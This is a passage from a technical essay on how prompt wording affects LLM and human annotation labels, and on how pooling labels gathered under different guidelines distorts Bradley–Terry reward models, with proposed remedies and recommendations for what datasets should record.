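Çelebi and Penczynski tested stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4, on three codebooks from experimental economics for classifying messages that players had sent during games. With one codebook, the models label whether a message is a promise. With the other two, they label how many steps of strategic reasoning it shows, using a technical numbering that few people outside the field would know. The table shows how often GPT 5.4 agreed with the human labels.

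| Task | One-line description | Full codebook, no examples | Full codebook with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning in a voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Reasoning in coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The two reasoning tasks are good evidence that a capable model can use a definition it could not have guessed. The promise task is less reassuring. GPT 5.4 already had a meaning for "promise", and the full written definition added only one point. The model still disagreed with the human labels on about a quarter of the messages, which suggests that the everyday meaning didn't match the codebook. Adding 21 worked examples roughly halved the disagreement. The examples may have contained part of the definition that the written rules left out, or they may have made the model apply rules it had read but not used, and the experiment doesn't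 distinguish between these explanations.

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, suspects that examples mostly remind a model of associations it already has. He cites an experiment in which replacing the examples' labels with random ones lowered performance by at most 5%. That experiment used simple language tasks, though, and a reminder of what "promise" usually means probably wouldn't have raised agreement by 14 points. Repeating the experiment with the promise codebook would show whether his explanation holds here.

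Pita also describes a case in which examples changed the direction of a model's errors. Without examples, the model marked comments as appealing to authority 96% more often than human coders did. With examples, it did so 38% less often than the coders. The comments and human labels were the same both times. If those labels represent the construct, the model was wrong in both cases.

### Is a 12-point gap a failure?

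In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a model to compare two business plans from an investor's viewpoint and choose which was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea and which was better written. They ran each question 20 times on the same pair of plans and recorded how likely the model was to choose each plan. These probabilities differed by 0.3 percentage points between the questions about success and quality of idea, and by 12 to 13 points between the question about writing and the other two.

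Camuffo and colleagues call the larger gap a "construct-failure signature". They think the model, without a detailed rubric, judges whatever quality the prompt suggests.

But the questions were about three different qualities. A well-written plan can still lose all the investor's money, so success and writing quality are clearly separate constructs, and a model that answers the questions should sometimes give different answers. On this point, the gap looks more like a rubric working as intended than a failure. Identical results for writing and success would have been more worrying, because they might have meant that the model was judging the prose whatever it was asked.

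The near-identical results for success and idea are harder to interpret. A good idea can fail because a larger company copies it, so a careful rater would sometimes answer the two questions differently. The model may have treated both questions as asking for general merit, or the plan with the better idea may also have had the better prospects. Repeated comparisons of one pair of plans can't show which explanation is right.

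We can't conclude, however, that the model understood the three questions. Camuffo and colleagues also reworded the question about success in ways meant to keep its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms made a difference of 3 points, which was not significant. Turning verbs into nouns made a difference of 16.5 points, and a version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. The 12-point gap between success and writing is therefore no larger than some gaps between versions of a single question. With one wording for each quality, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the word "written" and how much from the rest of the phrasing.

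A better experiment would use many pairs of plans, including good ideas in bad prose and bad ideas in good prose, with several wordings for each question. If, under nearly every wording, the answers about writing matched the quality of the prose and the answers about success matched the quality of the idea, the model's answers would be measuring separate constructs.

When Camuffo and colleagues added that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed a plan, the result differed by about 13 points from when they named an unknown backer. They treat this as contamination by prestige. But a rich backer is relevant evidence for a question about success, because money helps companies survive. Adding the same sentence to the question about writing would be a fairer test, because a famous backer doesn't make a plan better written.

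Asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of an investor moved the result by 69 points. This looks like bias, because a company's chance of success doesn't depend on who estimates it. But the model could also have taken "from your viewpoint as an environmental activist" to mean that environmental benefits count as success, which would be a different construct. The prompt doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

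### Text around the task and instructions for judging it

Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, distinguish the text around a task, including its tone and length, from instructions about how to reach a judgement. They cite an experiment with 100 versions of a prompt, ranging from 32 terse words to 563 words of mock-Shakespearean prose. Varying the surrounding text had little effect on how the ratings correlated, though it could still have raised or lowered them all.

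In their own experiment, they changed the judging instructions. GPT 4.1 read comments that 9,961 baseball fans had written after a game and predicted how each fan had rated the experience from 0 to 10. With a basic prompt, 67% of the predictions were within one point of the fan's rating. In a customized prompt, they instructed the model to look first for an overall verdict, then weigh the good against the bad, avoid penalizing small complaints too heavily, and give a written explanation. This raised the figure to 69%.

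With both prompts, the model's task was to predict the rating the fan had given. Its predictions had been almost a point too low on average, so the new instructions reduced a bias. In another task, the same instructions could be part of the specification. If a developer tells a model that compares medical answers to overlook small faults, the instruction helps define what "better" means, because there is no independent rating to predict. Whether an instruction about how to judge changes the construct therefore depends on whether something outside the prompt already determines the correct label.

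The experiment is only weak evidence that such instructions matter more than wrapping, because the gain was two points, the new prompt changed several things at once, and the 100 versions came from a different study with a different task. What the fans wrote affected accuracy far more than the prompt did. With the customized prompt, 86% of predictions were close for comments containing only positive keywords, compared with 44% for comments containing only negative ones. Some fans complained about the queues and then gave the game a 9, and rewording the prompt can't recover an opinion the comment doesn't contain.

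Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects from wording that was supposed to be equivalent. They gave five models five versions of each judging prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

| Comparison | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Models repeating an identical prompt | 0.89 |
| People labelling under different versions | 0.80 |
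| Models labelling under different versions | 0.40 |

This looks like framing bias, but the versions may not be fully equivalent. People who rated how closely the versions matched in the task they asked for gave an average score of 76 out of 100. One version asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense explanation of how ibuprofen affects the kidneys could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Some of the models' disagreement may come from giving such differences more weight than the people did.

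The prompts that left more undefined also tended to be less stable. Agreement averaged 0.69 when the models judged whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, but only 0.26 when they judged the "quality" of a conversation. Similarly, when Çelebi and Penczynski translated their full codebooks into Turkish or German and back into English, accuracy changed by less than one point for prompts without worked examples. But their smaller models were more sensitive to formatting and framing when the prompt had only one-line descriptions.

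They suggest that stability under rewording is a sign of a well-specified prompt. Their promise task shows why this can mislead. Labels from the full codebook were stable there too, but GPT 5.4's labels still differed from a quarter of the human labels until it was given examples. A model that applies the everyday meaning of "promise" regardless of the codebook will produce very stable labels, because rewording the codebook doesn't affect them. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual labels change, if as many become wrong as become right.

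Changes in a model's labels across prompts are more useful for finding difficult items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared each model's labels under different prompts and found that they generally varied more for texts on which human coders disagreed, though the pattern differed between models. A developer could therefore use this variation to find cases that the definition doesn't settle, and then ask people about them.

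### Runs that agree almost perfectly

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested whether a model's labels can be trusted when it gives the same label every time. The study used responses to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. For 348 of the responses, it had both a written submission and survey answers from the same organization or person. A model scored each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and support for making AI explainable.

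Over five runs, the model's scores agreed at 0.994 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect. Their correlations with the survey answers were 0.18 for rights, 0.10 for explainability and 0.03 for safety, so the safety score was almost no use for predicting how worried the respondents had said they were.

The reason seems to be that the prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was about them. An organization can discuss safety at length because regulators expect it to. Business associations, in particular, emphasized these issues much more in their submissions than in the survey.

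So the model may have measured the submissions quite well. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, since people may distort their answers. The scores could be good evidence of what organizations emphasize in public, even though they are poor evidence of private concern. Repeating the prompt could not have revealed the difference between concern and emphasis, because the question was the same in all five runs.

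### Which tests become easier?

The paraphrase design is much more practical when a model gives the labels. A developer can write 50 wordings for "better for patients" and 50 for "what a patient would rather receive", and apply them all to the same answers. The model can label an answer under each definition in a separate request, so the first definition doesn't affect the second label. A person who has seen both may start comparing them, and may also tire partway through. But the wordings may share a bias if another model writes them all.

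The developer can also easily test whether a model is using the definition of a riot or relying on the familiar word. The first step is to keep the definition and replace the name with "category 7". If many labels change, the name was influencing them. The developer can then reverse part of the definition, for example by including clashes with the police, and check that the labels for those clashes change and the others don't.

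Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, points out that a measurement can use a language model twice, once to write the answers and once to score them. Rewording a user's request may change the answers, while rewording the scoring instructions changes only how the model scores them. A developer can separate the two effects by saving the answers and varying only the scoring instructions. With human raters, each new wording of the instructions requires another round of paid work.

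A test of measurement invariance can also compare different models instead of different groups of raters. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same rubric for scoring how exposed jobs are to AI. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Camuffo and colleagues had six models compare their two business plans, and one chose the first plan every time while another chose it in 15% of runs. Since the wording was the same, the models must have interpreted it differently or had different biases. A result from one model therefore doesn't show that a rubric will work with another model, let alone with people.

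### Which tests lose their meaning?

When a person gives the same label two weeks later, that is some evidence of a settled view. But a model's consistency depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the output. Subasic and colleagues got a kappa of 0.89 from identical prompts with the temperature close to zero. When the temperature was 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39, about the same as when they reworded the prompts at the low temperature. Since the developer can make a model more or less consistent by changing this setting, consistency is a poor guide to whether the model has a view.

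Running a model 100 times gives a precise estimate of how that model responds to that prompt. This is very different from asking 100 people, because the runs all share the same training and the same errors in interpreting the prompt.

Asking for reasons is also less useful with a model. Hong and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not describe what produced its rating. People also misreport their reasons, but a model's explanation is easier to check by experiment. If the explanation for a lower rating is that the answer left out kidney damage, the developer can add a sentence about kidney damage and see whether the rating rises.

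The most basic problem is that "framing bias" suggests the rater already had a judgement to distort, and a model may not have one. Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 score whether one business plan was better than another, and its average score was 55 out of 100 with little reasoning and 65 with a lot. Neither score is a better measure of what the model "really" thought. A developer can only ask which is closer to something outside the model, such as how the businesses did or what experienced investors would say.

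The idea of framing bias in a model's labels therefore makes sense only when there is an outside target of this kind. Suppose a model chooses the blunt ibuprofen answer in 70% of runs when asked which is better and 55% when asked which it would rather receive. The 70% figure can be wrong, because one answer may serve patients better, but there may be nothing outside the model that could make the 55% figure wrong. If the developer asks instead which answer people taking lisinopril would rather receive, the model can be wrong again, and the developer can check by asking some of them.

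## What follows for treating instruction sensitivity as noise in preference learning?

Developers usually pool labels, whether from people or language models, to train a reward model. A standard reward model takes in a request and a response, but not the question the raters answered. If two wordings of that question produced different labels for similar answers, the training data will seem contradictory, and the usual procedure treats the contradictions as random error. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it means that an accident of data collection determines which answers the finished system prefers.

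### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For answers A and B to the same request,

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A score difference of 0 gives a predicted probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. We take the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to convert a share p back to a score difference. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Adding five points to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

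The formula allows for some disagreement. If 70% of raters choose A, it assigns a difference of 0.85 and treats the other 30% as ordinary variation, but it does not represent the cause of that variation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the model as deliberately minimal and useful because it makes training simple, rather than because it captures every source of variation in preferences.

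We can add the missing cause as an extra term for the wording, w:

P_w(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + e_w(A, B))

A developer who leaves out e_w treats the wording as noise. This assumes that wording effects average to zero and are unrelated to what the responses contain. We could make the first assumption true by definition if we defined r(A) − r(B) as the average over the wordings in the dataset, but the scores would then depend on the mixture of wordings.

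### When can a developer ignore the wording?

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion the rater applied. They prove that, given enough labels, the reward model will still rank responses by their average value under one main condition. Hidden context must shift the value of each response by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution.

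A large set of harmless paraphrases, assigned to raters at random, might come close to meeting this condition. A wording that makes raters equally harsh about everything is also safe, because it lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. "Forbid" and "allow" may differ in roughly this way.

Wording also matters less when one response is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard model is a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of the construct, have stable views, and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons with clear differences in quality meet these conditions.

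Even otherwise harmless noise weakens the preferences that a reward model learns. Suppose that A is truly one point better than B, and that two equally common wordings push the difference up or down by one point. Raters choose A 88% of the time under one wording and 50% under the other, or 69% overall. The reward model still prefers A, but it learns a difference of 0.8 points instead of 1.

The assumption that wording effects are unrelated to content is harder to defend. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a preference label as the result of several qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and of weights that depend on the comparison. A new wording could plausibly change those weights. Suppose the blunt ibuprofen answer, A, is two points more complete than the cautious answer, B, and B is two points more cautious than A. With one wording, raters give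 completeness a weight of 1 and caution 0.6, so A's advantage in weighted score is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and about 70% choose A. With another, the weights are 0.5 and 1.2, so A's advantage is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and about 20% choose A.

When two answers are equally cautious but one is two points more complete, the more complete answer wins under both wordings, with 88% and 73%. The same edit to the guideline changes the winner for the previous pair but not for this one, so its effect depends on what the answers contain.

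### One pair under two wordings

Suppose 70% of raters choose A when asked which answer is better, and 20% do when asked which is less likely to cause harm. A developer pools the labels without recording which guideline each rater followed.

| Labels from "better" | Labels from "less likely to cause harm" | Pooled share for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45% | B |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | Neither |
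| 80% | 20% | 60% | A |

The raters' views are the same in every row, but the winner changes because the developer bought more labels under one wording than the other. That imbalance may exist only because the second guideline came into use late in the project.

Collecting more labels won't help. In the 80/20 mixture, the usual margin of error is about 10 points either side of 60% with 100 labels, and about one point with 10,000. The larger sample gives the developer a very precise estimate of a number that isn't the answer to either question. The codebook simulation had the same problem, since better labelling only reproduced the incomplete definition more faithfully.

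A real dataset seldom has 100 labels for a single pair, so a reward model combines evidence from similar pairs, which can make the problem harder to notice. If annotators labeled mostly programming questions under the old guideline and mostly medical questions under the new one, the reward model may learn different standards for programming and medicine, although no one intended this.

### Pooling labels is not averaging scores

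A developer who treats pooling as a compromise between the two wordings is choosing one of two ways to average. Pooling averages the shares. Converting each share to a score difference first, then averaging those differences, gives a different result.

| | Share for A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Which is better?" | 70% | 0.85 |
| "Which is less likely to cause harm?" | 20% | −1.39 |
| Equal mixture, pooling the labels | 45% | −0.20 |
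| Equal mixture, averaging the scores | 43% | −0.27 |

The methods nearly agree here, and they agree even more closely with the 80/20 mixture. The gap grows when one wording produces an extreme result. Suppose A is preferred in 60% of the labels under a wording that supplies nine-tenths of them, and in 1% under a wording that supplies the rest. Pooling the labels gives A 54.1%, so A wins, but the weighted average of the score differences (0.41 and −4.60) is −0.09, so B wins.

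The curve relating score differences to shares is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Moving the share from 50% to 51% takes a change of 0.04 in the score difference, while moving it from 1% to 2% takes 0.70. Pooling therefore gives little extra weight to very strong preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out that standard methods recover the average score only if we ignore the curve's changing slope, and that this approximation is poor when preferences vary widely.

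They also prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model. To see why, suppose that under one wording A is two points better than B, and B is two points better than a third answer, C. Under the other wording, raters see no difference among the three. With equal numbers of labels from each wording, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. A single Bradley–Terry model would predict from those two results that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons, however many labels the developer collects.

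It isn't obvious which average a developer should use. Shirali and colleagues favour the average score when the hidden differences are between people, because it reflects how strongly each group feels. When the hidden difference is the wording, an extreme score may come from a strongly leading question, and the lower weight that pooling gives it might be an advantage. If the two wordings measure different constructs, either average also weights one construct against the other. The developer should choose those weights openly and not let the number of labels determine them.

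### Wording as hidden context

Pooling also affects how a reward model ranks more than two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which here is the average probability that a response beats another from the set. The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

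Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority need the information badly. Mentioning the grant has a high average benefit, but responses that mention it lose most comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor leaving it out.

The same argument works with question wording in place of income. If most labels come from a question about clarity and a few from a question about safety, an answer with a warning that makes it slightly less clear but much safer could lose most of its comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would then penalize the warning.

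The Borda count also depends on which other responses happen to be in the dataset. One of Shirali and colleagues' examples involves two equally common types of user, and two equally common wordings give the same arithmetic:

| Answer | Score under the first wording | Score under the second wording | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B has the highest average. If A and B are equally common among the responses sampled for comparison, the learned ranking puts B above A when C makes up 2% of the sample, but A above B when C makes up 4%. This happens because A and B are almost level when compared directly, but A beats C more often than B does, so extra comparisons with C raise A's score relative to B's. Most rankings are less finely balanced and won't change with such a small shift in sampling. Still, the example shows that even with unlimited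 data, the result can depend on how often C is sampled, which has nothing to do with the quality of A or B.

Pooling can also favour an answer that nobody especially likes. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda count. Guidelines that reward thoroughness in one batch and brevity in another might similarly lead a reward model to score medium-length answers highest.

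A developer can't fix any of this with better analysis of the pooled labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with the scores. In the earlier example, a pooled share of 54.1% could come from two wordings that gave 60% and 1%, in which case B has the higher average score, or from two that both gave 54.1%, in which case A does. The two datasets are identical unless they include a record of the wording.

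### A dataset with two questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of a hidden question on Anthropic's early preference data, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data, and a third on both. They gave each model pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an AI system into doing something harmful. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied.

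| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response about a quarter of the time. This is fairly good evidence that pooling two constructs can weaken a safety standard that one set of raters applied clearly. The conversations also differed, so this isn't a clean test of wording, and the models are now old.

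The researchers also trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that some hidden context affects the labels. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. Developers can also score each response by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that look good by one standard and bad by another. In the most successful version, this reduced the share of harmful responses preferred from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

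These methods don't require a record of the question each rater answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention a case where no such record could exist, in which raters interpret the same instructions differently. But a wide range of scores doesn't show why they vary, since two groups of raters with different values could produce the same range as one group given two sets of guidelines.

### Five ways to handle a known wording effect

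A developer who has recorded the wording has several options, and the right one depends on whether the wordings ask for the same construct.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average over paraphrases | The wordings ask for one construct and none is clearly better | Any bias they share will remain |
| Estimate the effect and remove it | One wording is a trusted reference | It may remove a real change of construct |
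| Give the reward model the criterion | The wordings ask for different constructs, and the system must switch between them | The model may ignore the criterion |
| Keep separate reward models | There are a few conflicting constructs, with plenty of labels for each | Each model learns from less data |
| Rewrite the guideline and relabel | The wording is leading or leaves out something important | The old labels may be unusable |

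A developer who averages over paraphrases of an instruction should assign them at random and in equal numbers within each kind of request. Otherwise, the mix of wordings will differ between kinds of request. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in individual wordings, but if one of two wordings is a leading question, the average still contains about half of its bias.

Removing a wording effect is more complicated for comparisons than for ratings. If a new wording raises every harm rating by ten points, the developer can subtract ten. A comparison has no such constant to subtract, because which answer we call A is arbitrary. An effect that favours A must depend on some feature of A, such as its position on the screen, its length or its caution. In the example with weights, the developer could estimate that the second wording adds 0.6 to the weight on caution and subtracts 0.5 from the weight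 on completeness. But the labels show only how the wordings differ, so someone still has to decide which wording had the right weights.

Training separate models postpones that decision until someone combines the scores. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) similarly treats the preferences of conflicting groups as separate objectives with possible trade-offs. Coyne's advice to collect separate labels for separate qualities also supports this approach, although Coyne allows that disagreement can count as noise when raters are only extending the designers' judgement.

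Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference labels. Shirali and colleagues looked for a direct method that reliably finds the best compromise between groups, given labels from every group on every pair. They found one that uses only the pairs on which all groups agree, and they prove that no such method can use the rest. Applied to wording, this method would discard every pair whose winner depends on the question, including the ibuprofen pair. That may be acceptable when the disputed pairs are unimportant, but they are often the reason for writing a detailed guideline.

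When every version of the guidelines has the same fault, the only remedy is to rewrite them. If none of them mentions kidney disease, averaging or adjusting the labels will not make the labels reflect it.

### Reward models that take in the criterion

Most recent work makes the criterion an input to the model. The score becomes r(c, x, y), where c is the criterion, x the request and y the response, and the Bradley–Terry formula stays the same. The blunt answer about ibuprofen can then have a high score for completeness and a low one for caution, so the model doesn't average conflicting labels into a single score.

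In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind on 248,000 general preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. They tested it on 3,725 pairs of texts, images, videos, sound clips and 3D objects, each with a human-written criterion. It chose correctly 65.36% of the time when ties were allowed, compared with 58.67% for a version trained without the criterion data. Without ties, the figures were 73.68% and 65.90%.

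The gain was very uneven. Accuracy with ties rose from 54.92% to 75.30% for text responses but fell slightly, from 59.14% to 58.35%, for images generated from text descriptions. The version without criteria also had 69,000 fewer training pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the team that built HelpSteer3-Preference, makes a closer comparison. The team used a language model to extract principles such as "clarity" from raters' written comments, along with whether each response satisfied them. They kept only principles that all three raters of a response had mentioned in some form, which reduced the number from about 1.2 million to 100,000. They then trained one reward model to judge whether a response satisfied a given principle, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on preferences between the same responses.

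| Test | Takes in a principle | Ordinary Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 78.5 |
| JudgeBench | 76.3 | 68.9 |
| PrincipleBench | 91.6 | 89.5 |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model recognizes correct responses. The researchers chose a suitable principle for each category in these tests, while the ordinary model received none. They also tried using a single principle throughout. On RM-Bench, a model trained only on "helpfulness" scored 79.9. The model trained on many principles scored 81.9 when asked only about accuracy and 83.6 when the principle varied by category. Choosing a principle to suit the category therefore accounted for only about a third of the five-point gain over the ordinary model on RM-Bench, but for most of the gain on JudgeBench.

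PrincipleBench is meant to test whether a model follows the stated principle, but the ordinary model scored 89.5 without receiving one. In most of its pairs, the response that satisfies the principle is probably better in other ways too. A harder test is a criterion that favours the response a model would otherwise reject. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy in such cases was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when the criterion agreed with the model's default preference. Both models are old, and current ones may do much better. But these are the cases that matter for instruction sensitivity, because a criterion doesn't need to be an input if it never changes which response is preferred.

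### Good scores without the criterion

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence against making the criterion an input. A language model wrote a short guideline for each pair of responses, and human raters used it when checking labels. The reward model, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on 26 million pairs, never received the guideline, yet its 8-billion-parameter version scored 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench. Both scores are higher than those of the 70-billion-parameter model that took a principle as input, though the two teams used different training data.

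The guidelines may have helped by improving the labels. In a small experiment, the researchers measured how much human checking improved a reward model with an initial average score of 71.0. When checkers saw only the conversation and responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. Giving them the guideline and other notes, such as the task type and how controversial it was, brought the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other tools brought it to 3.2. The gain from the notes is uncertain because each method used a different set of pairs, and models trained on those sets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points.

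A developer who wants one general standard may therefore do better to spend money on careful labelling than on a more complicated reward model. The Skywork results don't show that one score is enough when standards conflict, because the benchmarks have one correct winner for each pair, so a model can't score higher by changing its answer when the question changes.

More recent work often breaks the criterion into parts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a comparison combines all the criteria into one verdict. It has a model judge each rubric item separately, then adds up the weighted judgements to get a score. *CDRRM* (2026) instead gives the reward model the whole list of criteria together with both responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that rubrics separate deciding what a good response is from checking whether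 a particular response qualifies. The developer can then give caution more weight in medical answers without collecting new labels, much as Ruggeri and colleagues could change their table of categories.

Rubrics don't remove framing bias, since the wording of each item can still influence whoever judges it. A developer also shouldn't simply give the reward model the exact wording of every guideline, because a good model given "Which answer would a responsible person rather receive?" will learn to reproduce the biased answers to that question. Each construct should have its own criterion, shared by all the wordings that measure it, and the developer has to decide which wordings those are because a reward model can't.

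The written criteria can also differ from what raters had in mind. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of their training criteria after the fact, to support one of two existing responses. For the test set, three doctoral students wrote the criteria, and the team discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were too vague or too specific. Real guidelines also contain vague criteria, which are often the ones that raters interpret differently.

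### Could a richer noise model solve the problem?

Defenders of the standard approach can accept all this and reply that it calls for better statistics. As Ghafouri and colleagues describe this objection, researchers can already extend the Bradley–Terry model with a separate term for each rater or item, and other extensions could model any pattern in the inconsistencies.

They reply that a single noise distribution, however flexible, blurs the difference between non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A preference that depends on the framing is still informative as long as the framing stays fixed, while a non-attitude never is. They add that inconsistency in their data was associated with more lenient harm ratings, which symmetric noise would not produce. However, their measure of inconsistency has the problems already described.

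They also concede that if a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, we can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. They think this is often the right reading when the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations. But it is a mistake when the choice depends on the surface wording or the order of the answers, because the reward model should not learn those effects.

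The objection is partly right. If the wordings are recorded, a richer model can estimate how each one affects each kind of answer, which is much better than ignoring them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents differences between users with a latent variable, an unrecorded quantity that the model infers from the labels. A similar variable might represent the guideline when its wording isn't recorded. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because they concern anonymous, unconnected comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairs of labels from the same rater allow a partial correction. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for collecting preferences among three responses, because comparisons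 of two reveal too little about hidden differences.

But suppose such a model fits the data perfectly, with half the labels following a standard under which A gets 70% and half following one under which A gets 20%. Because of the identification problem, the developer still can't tell from the fit whether the second standard came from a question about harm, which they may want to keep, or from a leading question, which they should remove.

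A more practical defence is that treating disagreement as error often works. Liu and colleagues set aside about 14 million pairs whose labels failed their checks. Adding some of these pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were probably wrong, but the pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and some labels may have been correct under the instructions their raters received. The higher score shows that the reversed labels fit the benchmarks better, but not how many of the original raters had made a mistake.

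### What should a dataset record?

Later users can choose between these responses only if the dataset keeps the necessary information, most importantly an identifier for the exact guideline behind each label. That guideline includes the question, definitions, examples, answer options and screen layout. A general description in the accompanying paper isn't enough if the guideline changed during the project. If 8,000 labels are marked as coming from one wording and 2,000 from another, a later user can weight the two sets equally, use only one or train on the criterion, none of which is possible with only the pooled 60%.

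The dataset should also include a record of how the developer decided which raters saw each wording. If the developer assigned wordings at random, a difference in labels is evidence that the wording affected them. If one wording replaced another partway through data collection, the difference could also come from new raters, new requests or a newer model writing the responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs for checking whether labels reflect real preferences:

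- some items that the same raters label again in a later session
- equivalent items with different wording
- responses in random order
- information about the raters, with several items for each construct

They chose their two datasets partly because most widely used ones lack such features. Datasets also need individual labels and anonymous rater numbers, because a majority verdict hides both disagreement between raters and contradictions within one rater's labels. Developers should keep the labels they filter out and record why they removed them, since a later user may want to measure a different construct.

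None of this shows what the developer was trying to measure, so the dataset needs a statement of the construct and the purpose of the labels, written before collection began, and a note of which wordings the developer considered equivalent. Later users may disagree with the note, but they can then test it.

Instructions written after the labeling are a poor substitute for the originals. Liu and colleagues recorded five attributes for many of their pairs: the type of task, how objective the preference was, how controversial it was, which qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging the pair. These attributes are useful to anyone who relabels the data. But a language model drafted them from pairs that already had labels, so they describe how someone could judge the responses rather than what the original raters read.
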